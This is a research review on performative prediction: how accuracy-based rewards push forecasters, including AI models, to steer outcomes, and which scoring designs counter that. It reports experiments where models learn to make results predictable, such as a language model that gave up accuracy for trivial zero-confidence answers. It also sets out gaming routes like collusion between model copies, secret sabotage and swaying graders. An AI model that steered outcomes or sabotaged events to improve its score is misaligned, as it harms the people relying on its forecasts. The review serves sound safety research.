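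Accuracy can be a poor measure of a forecast's usefulness when the forecast affects the outcome. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, describes hospital models that predict which patients will soon return after discharge. Staff give high-risk patients extra follow-up care, and if the care works, the forecast turns out wrong. Other models predict death. A high predicted risk may lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the forecast then turns out right. An accuracy reward would penalise the model that helped its patients and favour the one that led to a death.

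Fybish and Susnjak also report that the philosopher Donal Khosrowi distinguishes two views of a forecast's influence. On the "appraisal" view, the influence can be a good thing, while on the "mitigation" view it should be counteracted. Khosrowi finds neither satisfactory, because under the appraisal view values may shape forecasts until nobody trusts them, and under the mitigation view real benefits may be lost, such as the follow-up care.

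Which loss matters more depends on the case. The 85% forecast misleads every potential backer by 10.5 points, but the extra 4.5 points in the chance of success change the result of only about one campaign in 22. The loss of honesty arguably matters more there. In the bank example, the forecast is off by just 5.4 points, and nearly all the harm comes from the run. Judged only on accuracy, the campaign forecast would look worse than the one that ruined the bank. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that their view of safety is simplistic, since it treats incentives for honesty as good and all others as problematic. They write that, ideally, a very capable forecasting system wouldn't consider how to influence the world at all.

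Most researchers in this field still treat the optimal forecast as the goal. In their survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) describe it as typically more desirable than the stable forecast because it achieves the lowest possible loss. They note that an optimal forecast is not necessarily stable, or a stable one optimal, although the two are close under certain assumptions.

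The optimal forecast is also much harder to find. A developer can check that a model is stable by deploying it and looking at the results, but checking that it is optimal requires knowing how the world would respond to every alternative. This gives some protection against steering, because a forecaster can't exploit reactions it doesn't know about. The protection weakens as the system publishes more forecasts and observes more reactions.

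Tests of a model also become less trustworthy when its forecasts influence outcomes. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study what happens when a developer trains a model on a small group and then releases it to everyone. In the worst case, the small group reacts in ways that confirm the forecasts while the wider population reacts against them, so the model does much worse after release than it did in testing. They derive upper limits on this gap and apply them to German employment records from 1975 to 2017, in a case where job centres offer training to people with a high predicted risk of long-term unemployment. As the forecasts send more people to training, there is a weaker guarantee that results from the small group will hold for the whole country.

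## Whether AI training produces this behaviour

A model can have an incentive to behave in some way without acting on it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls an incentive present if the behaviour would raise the model's score. The incentive is revealed if the training method would teach the behaviour to a capable enough model with enough experience, and hidden if it would not. It is pursued if the model behaves that way. For example, a model would score better on a test if it memorised the answers, but developers hide this incentive by keeping the test out of the training data.

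The mathematics of scoring rules shows only that there is an incentive to steer outcomes. Whether training produces steering depends on how the training method turns scores into changes in the model.

### Why past data gives no push toward steering

Developers train most models by gradient descent, which calculates what small change to each of the model's internal numbers would have improved its score on the training examples, then makes those changes. If the examples are past events, such as last year's weather, the changes can improve the score only by improving the forecasts, because they can't make the events more predictable.

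The same argument applies to some training on live events. Supervised learning treats each result as a fixed target and moves the next forecast toward it, so in the crowdfunding example it settles at the honest 70%, as ordinary retraining does. With reinforcement learning, a system could instead publish forecasts slightly above and below the current one and strengthen whichever scored better on average. This would lead it to 85%, the forecast with the best score, because reinforcement learning responds to the forecast's effect on the result, while supervised learning with the same score does not.

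### Four routes to steering

*Joint Scoring Rules* lists four ways a model could come to steer outcomes even if nobody deliberately trains it on the effects of its forecasts.

- **Search over forecasts.** A model might consider several possible forecasts, estimate the score that each would earn, and give the best one. If it understands how people will react, its estimates will include the reaction. Developers could build this search in, or the model could learn it.
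- **Selection between models.** Developers keep the versions that score best, and customers keep the products with the best records. A model that happens to make its outcomes more predictable will do well in both comparisons, even if no gradient ever pushed it that way.
- **Generalisation from historical data.** On past events, a model that tries to get a high score behaves exactly like one that simply reports what the evidence suggests. They may behave differently after release, when the model knows that its forecasts have effects.
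- **Training not based on gradients.** The argument from past data is about gradient descent, so it gives no assurance about powerful models developed in some other way.

Selection can favour steering only if models are scored on events they could influence. A developer who compares ten versions of a model on last year's elections can't select for it. It is harder to rule out that a model trained on past events would generalise to steering, because its record on those events wouldn't distinguish a habit of predicting events from a habit of making its forecasts come true. The toy experiment in *Joint Scoring Rules* doesn't test for this generalisation, since it deliberately trained models on how their forecasts changed the principal's choice.

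### Selection experiments with small models

Krueger and colleagues tested selection between models on tasks simple enough that a model would almost certainly pursue any incentive that training revealed. In one task, a model repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, and its penalty is the squared error. Predicting zero for both minimises the expected penalty in any single round. However, if the model predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other has no randomness in the next round. That prediction adds at least 0.25 to the expected penalty in the current round but removes the other number's variance in the next. The campaign forecaster makes the same kind of trade when it accepts an error in return for a more certain outcome.

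Models trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never made this trade. The researchers then added population-based training, in which many models train side by side and, at regular intervals, copies of the best 20% replace the worst 20%. In large populations, the models often made the trade. Gradient descent still didn't optimize for the next round, but a model that happened to predict above 0.5 tended to have a lower penalty when the models were compared, so copies of it spread.

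In a second task, an agent played a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting earned it half a point more than cooperating in the current round, but a full point less in the next. The researchers set the agent to maximise only its current reward, so it should always have defected, but population-based training again often produced cooperation.

Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of what each action earns, also produced this behaviour, without any selection between models. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. An agent that usually repeats its last move mostly defects after defecting, which earns −0.5, and cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0. Defection can then look no better than cooperation, even though it would earn more in every round. The agent did not need foresight to act on an incentive that its designers had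 tried to exclude.

The last experiment most closely resembles an accuracy reward in practical use. A simulated news service predicted which type of article each user would click, and population-based training selected for accuracy. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw became less likely to return. With population-based training, the service became accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests more and shifted the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user remained.

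The researchers had built these effects on users into the simulation, and ordinary training also caused some drift. Selection increased the drift among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate and reduced it among less accurate ones. This suggests that a model has to be fairly good at its task before it can exploit its influence.

Krueger and colleagues also tried moving the models between copies of the environment, so that the benefits of each model's influence went to the model that replaced it. This removed most of the unwanted behaviour in the two simple tasks but didn't work well for the news service. All of these models were tiny, and the prisoner's dilemma agent trained by selection had a single adjustable number. The experiments show that changing the training method can reveal an incentive even when the reward stays the same. They can't show how often this happens when large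 models are developed.

### Agents rewarded for avoiding surprise

Other researchers have deliberately rewarded agents for predictability. In *SMiRL*, Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) fitted a simple statistical model to the situations an agent had met so far in a game. The agent's reward was the logarithm of the probability this model gave to the next situation. This is the logarithmic score for a forecast of the agent's surroundings, and the agent could raise it by choosing where to go and what to do.

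The agent learned to play Tetris almost perfectly without seeing the game's score. In Tetris, new blocks keep arriving and fill the board unless the player clears them. The agent also learned to dodge fireballs in the shooting game Doom, and a simulated humanoid learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff. In a haunted house with pursuing enemies, an agent with an added exploration bonus accepted more surprise at first while it looked for the door to a safe room, where little would surprise it later.

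Reinforcement learning can therefore teach an agent to make its world predictable, and even to plan for it, when the reward depends on the effects of the agent's actions. The results look like good behaviour because surprise in these games usually means being hit, falling over or losing. Berseth and colleagues warn that in calm environments the agent may find trivial ways to keep things predictable, and they expected poor results on most Atari games for this reason.

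The predictable state doesn't have to be useful either. When the researchers initialised the statistical model with a picture of a Tetris board in a checkerboard pattern, the agent stacked its blocks to resemble it. The agent earned more reward for states that were more probable under the statistical model, just as a certain loss gets a better Brier score than an uncertain profit.

### Language models that preferred to be surely wrong

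The clearest evidence from language models comes from *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), in which models answer a question and then state their confidence $q$ that the answer is right. A model can't change which answer is correct, but it chooses which one to submit, so it controls how predictable its mark will be. It is in a similar position to the adviser who picks a project and forecasts the result.

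Suppose the reward depends only on the stated confidence, and the penalty is the squared gap between $q$ and the mark, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right and the model reports that chance honestly, its expected reward is

$$-p(1-p)^2 - (1-p)p^2 = -p(1-p) .$$

The accuracy reward is zero for an answer that is certain to be right and also for one that is certain to be wrong. A good attempt at a hard question, with a 50% chance of being right, earns −0.25. Answers that are certain to be wrong are easy to find, so an agent can get the highest reward by giving one every time and reporting zero confidence.

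Damani and colleagues therefore add one point for a correct answer. An honest model's expected reward becomes

$$p - p(1-p) = p^2 ,$$

which always rises with the chance of being right. The total reward is the same as under the asymmetric rule for a principal who knows which outcome is good. With the logarithmic score in place of the Brier score, the expected reward is $p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$, which doesn't always rise.

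| Chance that the answer is right | Confidence alone (Brier) | Correctness plus Brier | Correctness plus logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | −0.19 | 0.06 | −0.31 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 75% | −0.19 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Under the logarithmic version, an answer that is certain to be wrong beats any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues prove that the combined reward favours the most accurate answer as long as, at every stated confidence, the points for a correct answer are at least equal to the penalty for a right answer minus the penalty for a wrong one. For the Brier score this difference is never more than 1, so one point is just enough. If a correct answer earned only half a point, the model would do better with an answer certain to be wrong whenever its best attempt had less than a 50% chance of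 being right. For the logarithmic score the difference has no upper limit, so no fixed number of points is always enough.

One point is enough here because an answer is either right or wrong, so its value and its predictability both depend on the same number $p$. The proof doesn't carry over to an agent that forecasts revenue, because two projects can have almost the same average value and very different predictability. That is why no fixed weight on value was enough for every choice between projects.

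### What the models learned

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a set of factual questions that each need information from two paragraphs. To create real uncertainty, they removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third.

A model trained only for correct answers reached 63.0% accuracy but was very overconfident. Its calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right, was 0.37. Adding the Brier term reduced the calibration error to 0.03, with an accuracy of 62.1%. On six other sets of questions, the model trained with the Brier term had a calibration error of 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the model trained only for correctness, and its accuracy was slightly higher.

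The researchers also took a model already trained to answer correctly and continued training it with only the reward for confidence. Its accuracy fell to zero. It gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, so its calibration was perfect. In this case, the reward did lead a language model to make its own results predictable by giving up an ability it already had. When the researchers applied the same reward only to the part of the output that discussed and stated the confidence, and not to the answer, accuracy stayed at 62.0%.

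The logarithmic version gave mixed results. In a toy task, the model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to guess the next draw, though it could also give an invalid answer with zero confidence. The best guess's chance of being right was usually well below the 65% threshold, and the model trained with the logarithmic score soon gave the invalid answer almost every time. The model trained with the Brier score kept guessing and was right 34.4% of the time.

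On HotpotQA, however, the logarithmic version didn't collapse. It reached 59.5% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.07. Damani and colleagues think the outcome depends on the data and the model's size. The instructions may also have mattered, since those in the toy task explicitly allowed the model to give the invalid answer. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model sometimes tries, and a model trained to answer questions may rarely try a deliberately wrong answer unless someone suggests it.

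Later work shows that a model can also fail to follow an incentive its developers intended. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) first told a model how heavily the reward would penalise mistakes and let it decline to answer. When mistakes carried no penalty, declining could never score higher than guessing, yet the trained model still declined too often. It hardly adjusted to the stated penalty. The researchers then averaged the reward over all penalty levels, which gave the same formula of correctness plus a Brier term. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with this formula on mathematics matched the calibration of much more accurate models such as Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on factual questions.

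*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extends the reward to several answers, each with its own confidence. Every right answer earns a full point, while the Brier penalty is averaged over them all, so correctness outweighs calibration by more than in the original reward. On a set of medical cases, the model trained this way named more correct diagnoses per case than a single-answer model sampled repeatedly.

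These experiments show that training can teach a language model to choose a predictable result over a good one, but in all of them the model controlled only its own answer. None of them shows a model changing events in the world to match a forecast, which would take more steps and usually be harder to discover by trial and error.

### Forecasting agents and their means of influence

Agents that forecast real events come closer to that situation. Recent systems differ in what they reward and in whether the outcome is still undecided when the agent makes its forecast.

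| System | Source of the reward | Outcome at the time of the forecast | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AlphaBet* | Brier score | Already settled | Archived news, calculations |
| *FutureWorld* | Accuracy, once the event resolves | Open | Web search |
| Chai and colleagues | Grades from another language model | Not used in training | Web search, page reading, notes |
| Murphy | None, because the agent is prompted and not trained | Already settled | Search limited by date, data lookup |

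In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) avoid rewarding agents based on outcomes for practical reasons. Events can take weeks or months to resolve, and a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound forecast. They examined 150 forecasting attempts by leading agents on 30 live questions and found that attempts with reasoning errors predicted the right outcome about as often as attempts without them. In their system, another language model grades each stage of the agent's research without knowing the outcome. It checks the choice of searches, the treatment of evidence, the reasoning, the support for the probabilities and the accuracy of the agent's notes.

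Their best model had an average squared error of 0.151 on ForecastBench, a standard set of forecasting questions, compared with 0.184 for GPT-5.5. An agent trained this way gets no extra reward when its forecast comes true, so this reward gives it no reason to interfere with events. But the reward does encourage it to produce research that the grading model scores highly, whether or not the research is sound.

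The agent in Murphy (2026), *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, can't influence the outcomes it forecasts, because the 400 test questions concern past dates. It makes five independent attempts at each question and combines their probabilities, so it produces several forecasts without searching for the one that would score best.

Of the four systems, only *FutureWorld* rewards its agent based on an outcome that is still undecided when the agent predicts it, and the agent can do little more than search the web and submit probabilities.

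If such an agent gained tools that could affect events, some training methods would weaken its incentive to steer without removing it. Damani and colleagues and Chai and colleagues use methods that compare several attempts at the same question and strengthen the better ones. With live events, all the attempts would face the same outcome. Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and one attempt makes it certain and forecasts 100%, while the others honestly forecast 70%. The steering attempt gets a Brier score of 1, but the others now get 0.82 instead of the 0.58 they could have expected. Its lead of 0.18 means training would still strengthen it, but less than if its interference had affected only its own result, which would have given it a lead of 0.42.

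Xu and colleagues report that some developers reward forecasters for matching financial market prices, which give feedback much sooner than final outcomes do. An agent that could also trade would have a more direct means of influence, because it might move the price toward its own forecast, particularly in a market with few traders.

No forecasting agent has been shown to steer an outcome in this way. In their survey, Xu and colleagues conclude that existing evaluations "do not yet establish reflexive effects", meaning effects of forecasts on the outcomes they predict. Some of the evaluations replay historical markets, which can't react to forecasts, and results from a proposed live evaluation are still pending. None of the four systems in the table has been shown to steer an outcome either, but they had little or no means of doing so, so we can infer little from their record about agents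 with more powerful tools.

A direct test of whether training on historical data generalises in this way would take a model trained to forecast only past events and give it a task in which it both forecasts a result and affects it. The same model from before its forecasting training would also do the task. If the trained version more often chose a predictable option over a better one, the accuracy reward would have caused the habit, even though the model was never rewarded for influencing results during training.

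## Ways to reward accuracy without rewarding influence

A forecaster that influences the outcome can raise its score by forecasting better or by making the outcome easier to forecast. Researchers have proposed several ways to reward only better forecasting. Each depends on assumptions about how the influence works, and most assume that the forecaster can do nothing except forecast.

### A forecast for each possible action

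*Joint Scoring Rules*, by Rubi Hudson, describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. Some patients have a 90% risk without the extra care and a 20% risk with it. No forecast for these patients can be right, because a forecast above 70% triggers the care and lowers the risk to 20%, while any other forecast leaves it at 90%. A system that retrains on its results keeps switching between forecasts of 20% and 90%. A system that maximises its expected score forecasts exactly 70%, the closest it can get to 90% without triggering the care, so the patients don't get the extra care.

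The unit could instead ask for two conditional forecasts, one for each action. The right answers are 20% with extra care and 90% without, whatever the forecaster reports, because the report affects the patient only through the choice of care. Boeken and colleagues prove that if a designer knows only which things influence which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist exactly when the forecast can affect the outcome only through the action.

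The condition fails if the options are too coarse. In Hudson's example, a diner asks how much they would enjoy each nearby restaurant without specifying the dish, so the forecast can still influence what they order. Finer options reduce the scope for influence. The list can be long because the diner can repeatedly compare one half of the remaining options with the other, which takes about ten comparisons for a thousand options.

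Conditional forecasts make a right answer possible, but an ordinary accuracy reward still favours making the better option look worse than it is. With honest forecasts, the expected squared error is 0.16 if the patient gets the extra care and 0.09 if not. The forecaster therefore scores better if it reports a 90% risk without the care and, say, 95% with it, so that the unit withholds the care. It no longer gains by misreporting the risk for the action taken, but it can gain by misreporting the risk for the alternative to change which action the unit chooses.

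Boeken and colleagues also prove that, without limits on how people might react to conditional forecasts, an ordinary scoring rule can reward false forecasts, even for the action people take. For example, a decision-maker might choose the less predictable option whenever the forecasts are roughly right. Fixing this therefore requires controlling how the decision-maker chooses or changing what the score measures.

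### Choosing at random

Chen and Kash (2011) take the first approach in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*. They consider a company that asks an expert how likely each of several marketing campaigns is to reach a sales goal. They prove that a strictly proper payment exists if the company chooses a campaign at random and always gives every campaign some chance.

In the simplest version, the principal divides an ordinary score by the probability with which it chose the action. In the earlier example, two actions have a 50% and a 25% chance of success, so honest forecasts have expected Brier scores of 0.5 and 0.625. If the principal chooses the action with the better forecast 90% of the time, it chooses the other only 10% of the time, but then multiplies the score by ten. The adviser's expected total is therefore 0.5 + 0.625 = 1.125 whichever action is the favourite. The adviser could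 still make the second action the favourite by reporting 20% for the first, but this would lower its expected total to 0.945.

Wang and Pfeiffer (2022) tested this with simulated learning agents in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*. The principal had to pick one of two urns and wanted one in which two-thirds of the balls were red. The agents drew balls and reported the probability that each urn was of this type. The principal then chose at random, with a 90% chance of taking the more promising urn and a 10% chance of taking the other, and the agents' scores were divided by the probability of the choice made. The agents learned to report almost exactly what the evidence implied, but the principal's results were somewhat worse than they could have been because it sometimes took the less promising urn.

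When the principal always chose the urn with the better forecast, a single agent could get more reward by lying. In most runs it still learned to report accurately, but in some it learned to understate its forecast for one urn after drawing a red ball from the other. Wang and Pfeiffer conclude that this kind of manipulation is difficult to learn by small adjustments, because understating a forecast too little to change the choice doesn't increase the reward. When three agents reported in turn, the first learned to exaggerate both forecasts and got most of the reward, and the other two corrected its exaggerations.

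Choosing actions at random doesn't by itself keep experts honest when a principal asks several in turn and pays each for improving on the previous forecast. In an example from Chen and Kash, two actions have an 80% and a 70% chance of success, and the current forecasts are already correct. With a payment rule that would make a single expert honest, the next expert earns most by changing both forecasts to 75%. The expert gains only about 0.005 points, but the principal can no longer tell which action is better. Wang and Pfeiffer's method avoids this because it divides the whole payment, including the deduction for the previous forecast, by the probability of choosing that action.

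The greater difficulty is that the principal has to be willing to take every action. If the intensive care unit randomly withheld the extra care from 10% of the patients who need it, the overall risk of death among patients who need it would rise from 20% to 27%. Withholding it from one in a thousand would do far less harm, but the unit would have to multiply the scores from those rare cases by a thousand. A developer would also need about 100,000 decisions to get a hundred such cases for training.

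Hudson points out that people often can't commit to taking a terrible action at random and may not know the exact probabilities with which they choose. An adviser who expects the principal to back out can lie about the terrible actions without risk. A principal who openly rules out some actions usually has to accept a weaker guarantee. Chen and Kash show that no payment can then strictly reward honesty about the excluded actions if forecasts for them could change without affecting the choice.

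### Forecasters who compete

Hudson's own solution lets the principal always take the action that looks best. Two or more forecasters each report on every action, and each one's reward is its own ordinary score minus the average score of the others:

$$S_i = s(p_i) - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} s(p_j) .$$

Here $s(p_i)$ is forecaster $i$'s score for the action taken, under a symmetric, strictly proper rule, and $n$ is the number of forecasters. The rewards always add up to zero. If the principal takes a more predictable action, honest forecasters all get higher ordinary scores, and the increases cancel out.

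When forecasters disagree, the principal in the main version believes the most favourable forecast for each action and then takes the action that looks best. The next table applies this rule to the same two actions, using the Brier score. Both forecasters know the true chances and honestly report 25% for the second action.

| A's forecast for the first action | B's forecast for the first action | Action taken | A's reward | B's reward |
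|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (honest) | 50% (honest) | First | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 50% (honest) | First | −0.18 | 0.18 |
| 20% | 20% | Second | 0 | 0 |

A lone adviser could gain by understating the first action. Here, adviser A loses by doing so if adviser B is honest. If both understate it, either can gain 0.18 by switching to an honest forecast.

The proof generalises this reasoning. A forecaster who is honest about every action can't expect less than zero, because under a proper rule a rival's forecast can't be expected to score better than an honest one. In an equilibrium, no forecaster would gain by changing only their own reports. Since the rewards add up to zero, every forecaster must then expect exactly zero, which rules out any lie that a rival could exploit. If someone understates the best action and the principal passes it over, a rival can forecast it honestly, get it chosen and expect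 more than zero. If someone overstates a worse action and the principal takes it, a rival can expect more than zero by forecasting that action honestly. In every equilibrium, the principal therefore takes the best action and gets honest forecasts for it. Othman and Sandholm had shown that this is impossible with one adviser and a symmetric rule.

Hudson also proves that any symmetric rule that gives these guarantees whatever the principal's preferences must subtract the average of the rivals' scores in this way. Such rules can differ only by an added amount that depends on the rivals' reports alone. Hudson concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident, so developers would have to build them in.

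The basic design gives forecasters no reason to lie about actions that the principal doesn't take, but little reason to forecast them carefully. A principal that wants reliable forecasts for those actions can sometimes choose at random. Unlike Chen and Kash's company, it can limit the random choice to actions it would be willing to take if it knew the truth. For example, the intensive care unit could choose at random between two reasonable treatments without ever withholding treatment.

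The principal must also be able to say which set of probabilities it prefers. In an online comment, Hudson writes that this is already a problem with ten or more outcomes. In another comment, under the post *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson suggests having AI systems debate what the forecasts mean. Honest forecasts would give the debaters a fixed set of facts, so they could mislead only by choosing which facts to mention.

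### The zero-sum experiment

Hudson tested the design on small neural networks in a simulated world with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated network set the true probabilities. The simulated principal had randomly generated preferences and usually took the action that looked best. Training adjusted each model according to both the accuracy of its forecasts and their effect on the principal's choice, so the ordinary accuracy reward directly encouraged manipulation.

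Under that reward, the models became the most accurate of all on the actions the principal took. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and around the same time the principal's utility levelled off. Manipulation reinforced itself during training. Once a model's forecast for some action was poor, the model gained reward by making sure the principal didn't take that action, and it lost reward by correcting the forecast if the correction made the principal more likely to choose the action.

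With zero-sum rewards, both kinds of accuracy kept improving and the principal's utility kept rising. Hudson tried two versions, which worked about equally well. In one, a model competed against an identical copy of itself. In the other, randomly switching off parts of the network produced two slightly different forecasts from the same model.

A second experiment started with models that had already learned to manipulate. Removing the reward for influence, as training on past data would do, reduced the manipulation. Zero-sum training with two slightly different forecasts reduced it faster and further. Hudson suggests that the differences reward the more accurate forecaster for getting a neglected action chosen, which breaks the cycle.

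The results held when Hudson switched to the Brier score, averaged the forecasts or used more than two forecasters. They show that the incentives work on small networks in training, which the proof alone couldn't establish. The experiments didn't test language models or forecasters with separate sources of information, and the networks could affect the world only through their forecasts.

### When rivals collude, know more or can act

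The forecasters' total reward is always zero, so collusion can't raise it. An earlier version of *Joint Scoring Rules* shows that cooperation can even help. If the principal averages three or more forecasts, one honest forecaster may not be able to get an action chosen when the others understate how good it is. But all the forecasters except one can do so together, and they profit at the expense of the one who lied.

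However, forecasters who all tell the same lie don't lower their scores. In the last row of the table, both understate the first action and still get zero. The chance to gain 0.18 by dropping the shared lie should deter rivals who distrust each other. It may not deter two copies of the same model if each can rely on the other to reason as it does. If both also preferred the second action for some other reason, they could lie to promote it without lowering their scores.

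Unequal information is a more basic problem, because the theorem assumes that all forecasters know the true probabilities. Chen and Kash repeat an example from Othman and Sandholm in which the current forecasts for two actions are 80% and 30%, but a better-informed trader knows that the true chances are 80% and 75%. The trader gets paid for correcting the second forecast only if the principal takes the second action, so the trader does best by reporting 81% for it so the principal will choose it.

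The same thing can happen under zero-sum scoring. Suppose the better-informed forecaster knows that two actions have 80% and 75% chances of success, while its rival reports 80% and 30%. If it reports honestly, the principal takes the first action, and it scores zero because both forecasters gave that action the same chance. If it reports 81% for the second action, the principal takes that one instead, and the forecaster gains about 0.40 points on the Brier score. Exaggerating raises its score as long as its own error is smaller than its rival's. Reporting 96% for the second action would still do so if the first had a 95% chance of success, so a wide gap in knowledge can cause serious harm. Hudson considers this less worrying when both forecasts come from one model, and the experiment with slightly different forecasts supports that view. Hudson acknowledges that a theorem for forecasters who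 know different things would still be valuable.

The commenter harsimony asked in *All of harsimony's Comments + Replies* whether competing forecasters would try to make the world less predictable to hurt their rivals. Hudson replied that the design also prevents this, because if everyone has the same information, extra randomness lowers all scores equally and the differences between them stay the same.

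That answer doesn't hold if a forecaster can act in secret. Suppose two agents forecast whether a product will launch on time, and both believe the chance is 90%. One of them secretly delays the launch and forecasts a certain delay. It gets a Brier score of 1 and its rival gets −0.62, so its zero-sum reward is 1.62, compared with zero for an honest forecast. If the agent were rewarded only for its own Brier score, the same sabotage would raise its expected score from 0.82 to 1. Competition makes the gain from sabotage nine times as large because the rival's error also adds to the agent's reward. Hudson's defence is that a model built only to predict can't take such actions, but an agent with tools can.

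### Subtracting what the forecaster stands to gain

An adviser may also have a personal interest in the decision. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, imagines a mayor who asks a weather forecaster about rain before booking either the town park or a private banquet hall owned by the forecaster's relative. Boutilier proposes paying the forecaster a proper score minus whatever the forecaster gains from the decision.

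Suppose the mayor books the hall if the forecast chance of rain is above 50%, the true chance is 40%, and a booking is worth 0.3 points to the forecaster. An honest forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.52, where higher is better. Reporting 51% lowers the score to about 0.50 but adds 0.3 for the booking, for a total of 0.80. If the mayor subtracts 0.3 from the forecaster's score whenever she books the hall, the dishonest forecast totals only 0.50, less than the honest one. Boutilier proves that every proper reward for such an expert has this form.

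The principal rarely knows the adviser's interest exactly. If it knows each stake to within a range of width $\delta$, the adviser can gain at most $2\delta$ by lying, or $\delta$ if the principal always uses the same point in the range, such as the middle, as its estimate. The incentive to lie is strongest near the threshold between two decisions, where the wrong choice harms the principal least. An adviser may also refuse to take part if it expects the principal to make the decision it favours anyway. To prevent this, the principal may have to add a payment as large as the adviser's stake, so Boutilier recommends choosing advisers whose interests are small or match the principal's.

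Boutilier assumes that everyone sees the outcome whatever the principal decides. For example, everyone sees whether it rains, whichever venue the mayor books. This method doesn't solve the problem of the adviser who prefers predictable products, because a firm that launches one product never learns how the other would have sold, and because the adviser's stake in the decision comes from the score itself.

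A second repair from Boeken and colleagues subtracts this kind of stake. They charge the forecaster only for the forecast's error and leave out the event's own uncertainty. The principal can't see the true chance, but it can estimate the error from repeated cases. If the forecast is $f$ and a share $\hat p$ of $n$ cases succeed, the penalty is

$$(\hat p - f)^2 - \frac{\hat p (1 - \hat p)}{n - 1} .$$

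Suppose a site forecasts 70% for ten similar campaigns and eight succeed. The first term is 0.010 and the second is 0.018, so the penalty is −0.008. The penalty for a single batch can be negative, but on average it equals the squared gap between the forecast and the true chance. In the crowdfunding example, publishing 85% would now bring an average penalty of 0.011, compared with zero for the honest 70%. The adviser choosing between products also has no reason to prefer the predictable one, because an honest forecast for either has an expected penalty of zero.

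This method needs at least two results for each action under the same forecast, so it can't score a single product launch. It also doesn't reward the forecaster for choosing the self-fulfilling forecast with the best outcome. In the bank example, the expected penalty is zero for forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90%, so the newspaper's AI no longer gains by announcing that a run is certain, but it gains nothing by choosing 10% over 90%. The proof also assumes that the forecaster knows how likely each outcome is. An agent that can't tell whether a chance is 60% or 80% would forecast 70% and expect an error of 0.01, which it could avoid by making the event certain.

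### Audits and independent graders

A principal could also audit the forecaster. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to a model like the crowdfunding example. The further the forecast is from the chance the event would have on its merits, the more likely the forecaster is to fail the audit and be penalized.

An audit can penalize forecasts that depart from the merits. Under squared error, if the expected penalty equals the squared gap between the forecast and the merits, the best-scoring forecast for the 70% campaign falls from 85% to 74.3%. If the penalty is five times as large, the best-scoring forecast falls to 71.1%. Chan proves that no finite penalty lowers it all the way to 70% under any strictly proper scoring rule, because a very small exaggeration carries almost no risk of failing the audit.

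The principal can make honesty the forecaster's best strategy by paying a fixed fee, rather than paying for accuracy, and auditing the forecasts. The forecaster can then affect only its penalty from the audit, which is lowest for an honest forecast. This resembles paying a professional a salary and dismissing them for misconduct. But the auditor needs an independent estimate of the true probability, and Chan notes that a false forecast may look as plausible as the truth.

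Chan was also unsure how anyone could penalize an algorithm. A developer who trains a model by reinforcement learning can subtract the penalty from its reward. Chai and colleagues use research grades as a reward, which is close to a fixed fee with an audit, but the forecaster still has a reason to influence the auditor.

*Beyond Self-Resolution*, by Nicolas Della Penna, calculates how much loss such influence can cause. The paper describes a marketplace where AI providers bid to move a company's software to a new system. If a single language model read the bids, picked a provider, judged the work and decided the payment, the winner's own report would influence how its work was judged. Della Penna proposes letting the reports influence the choice of provider but basing payment on evidence the provider can't write, such as hidden tests and records of what the software did.

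Complete independence may be impractical, so suppose the probability of any verdict can differ by up to $\varepsilon$ from what it would be under an independent grader. If payments vary over a range $L$, the advantage of honesty shrinks by at most $2L\varepsilon$. Half of this comes from reports that sway the verdict and half from advisers who pander to a bias the grader already has. For example, suppose payments run from 0 to 1 and honesty would earn 0.06 more than the best lie under an independent grader. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.02, this advantage shrinks by at most 0.04, so honesty still earns more. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, it could shrink by 0.10, so honesty is no longer guaranteed to earn more.

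Higher pay can outweigh a fixed outside interest, like the weather forecaster's interest in the banquet hall. It doesn't help when the grader can be swayed, because multiplying every payment by ten also multiplies the possible loss by ten. In that case, the principal has to make the grading more independent. Sending a random half of the cases to a fully independent grader would halve $\varepsilon$.

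Della Penna treats random choice, zero-sum scores and Boutilier's deductions as interchangeable ways to give honesty an advantage, which independent grading then protects. Collusion remains unsolved. Independent grading is also harder to maintain when agents can act, because hidden tests help little if the agent can modify the system that runs them.

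## Paying the agent a share of the result

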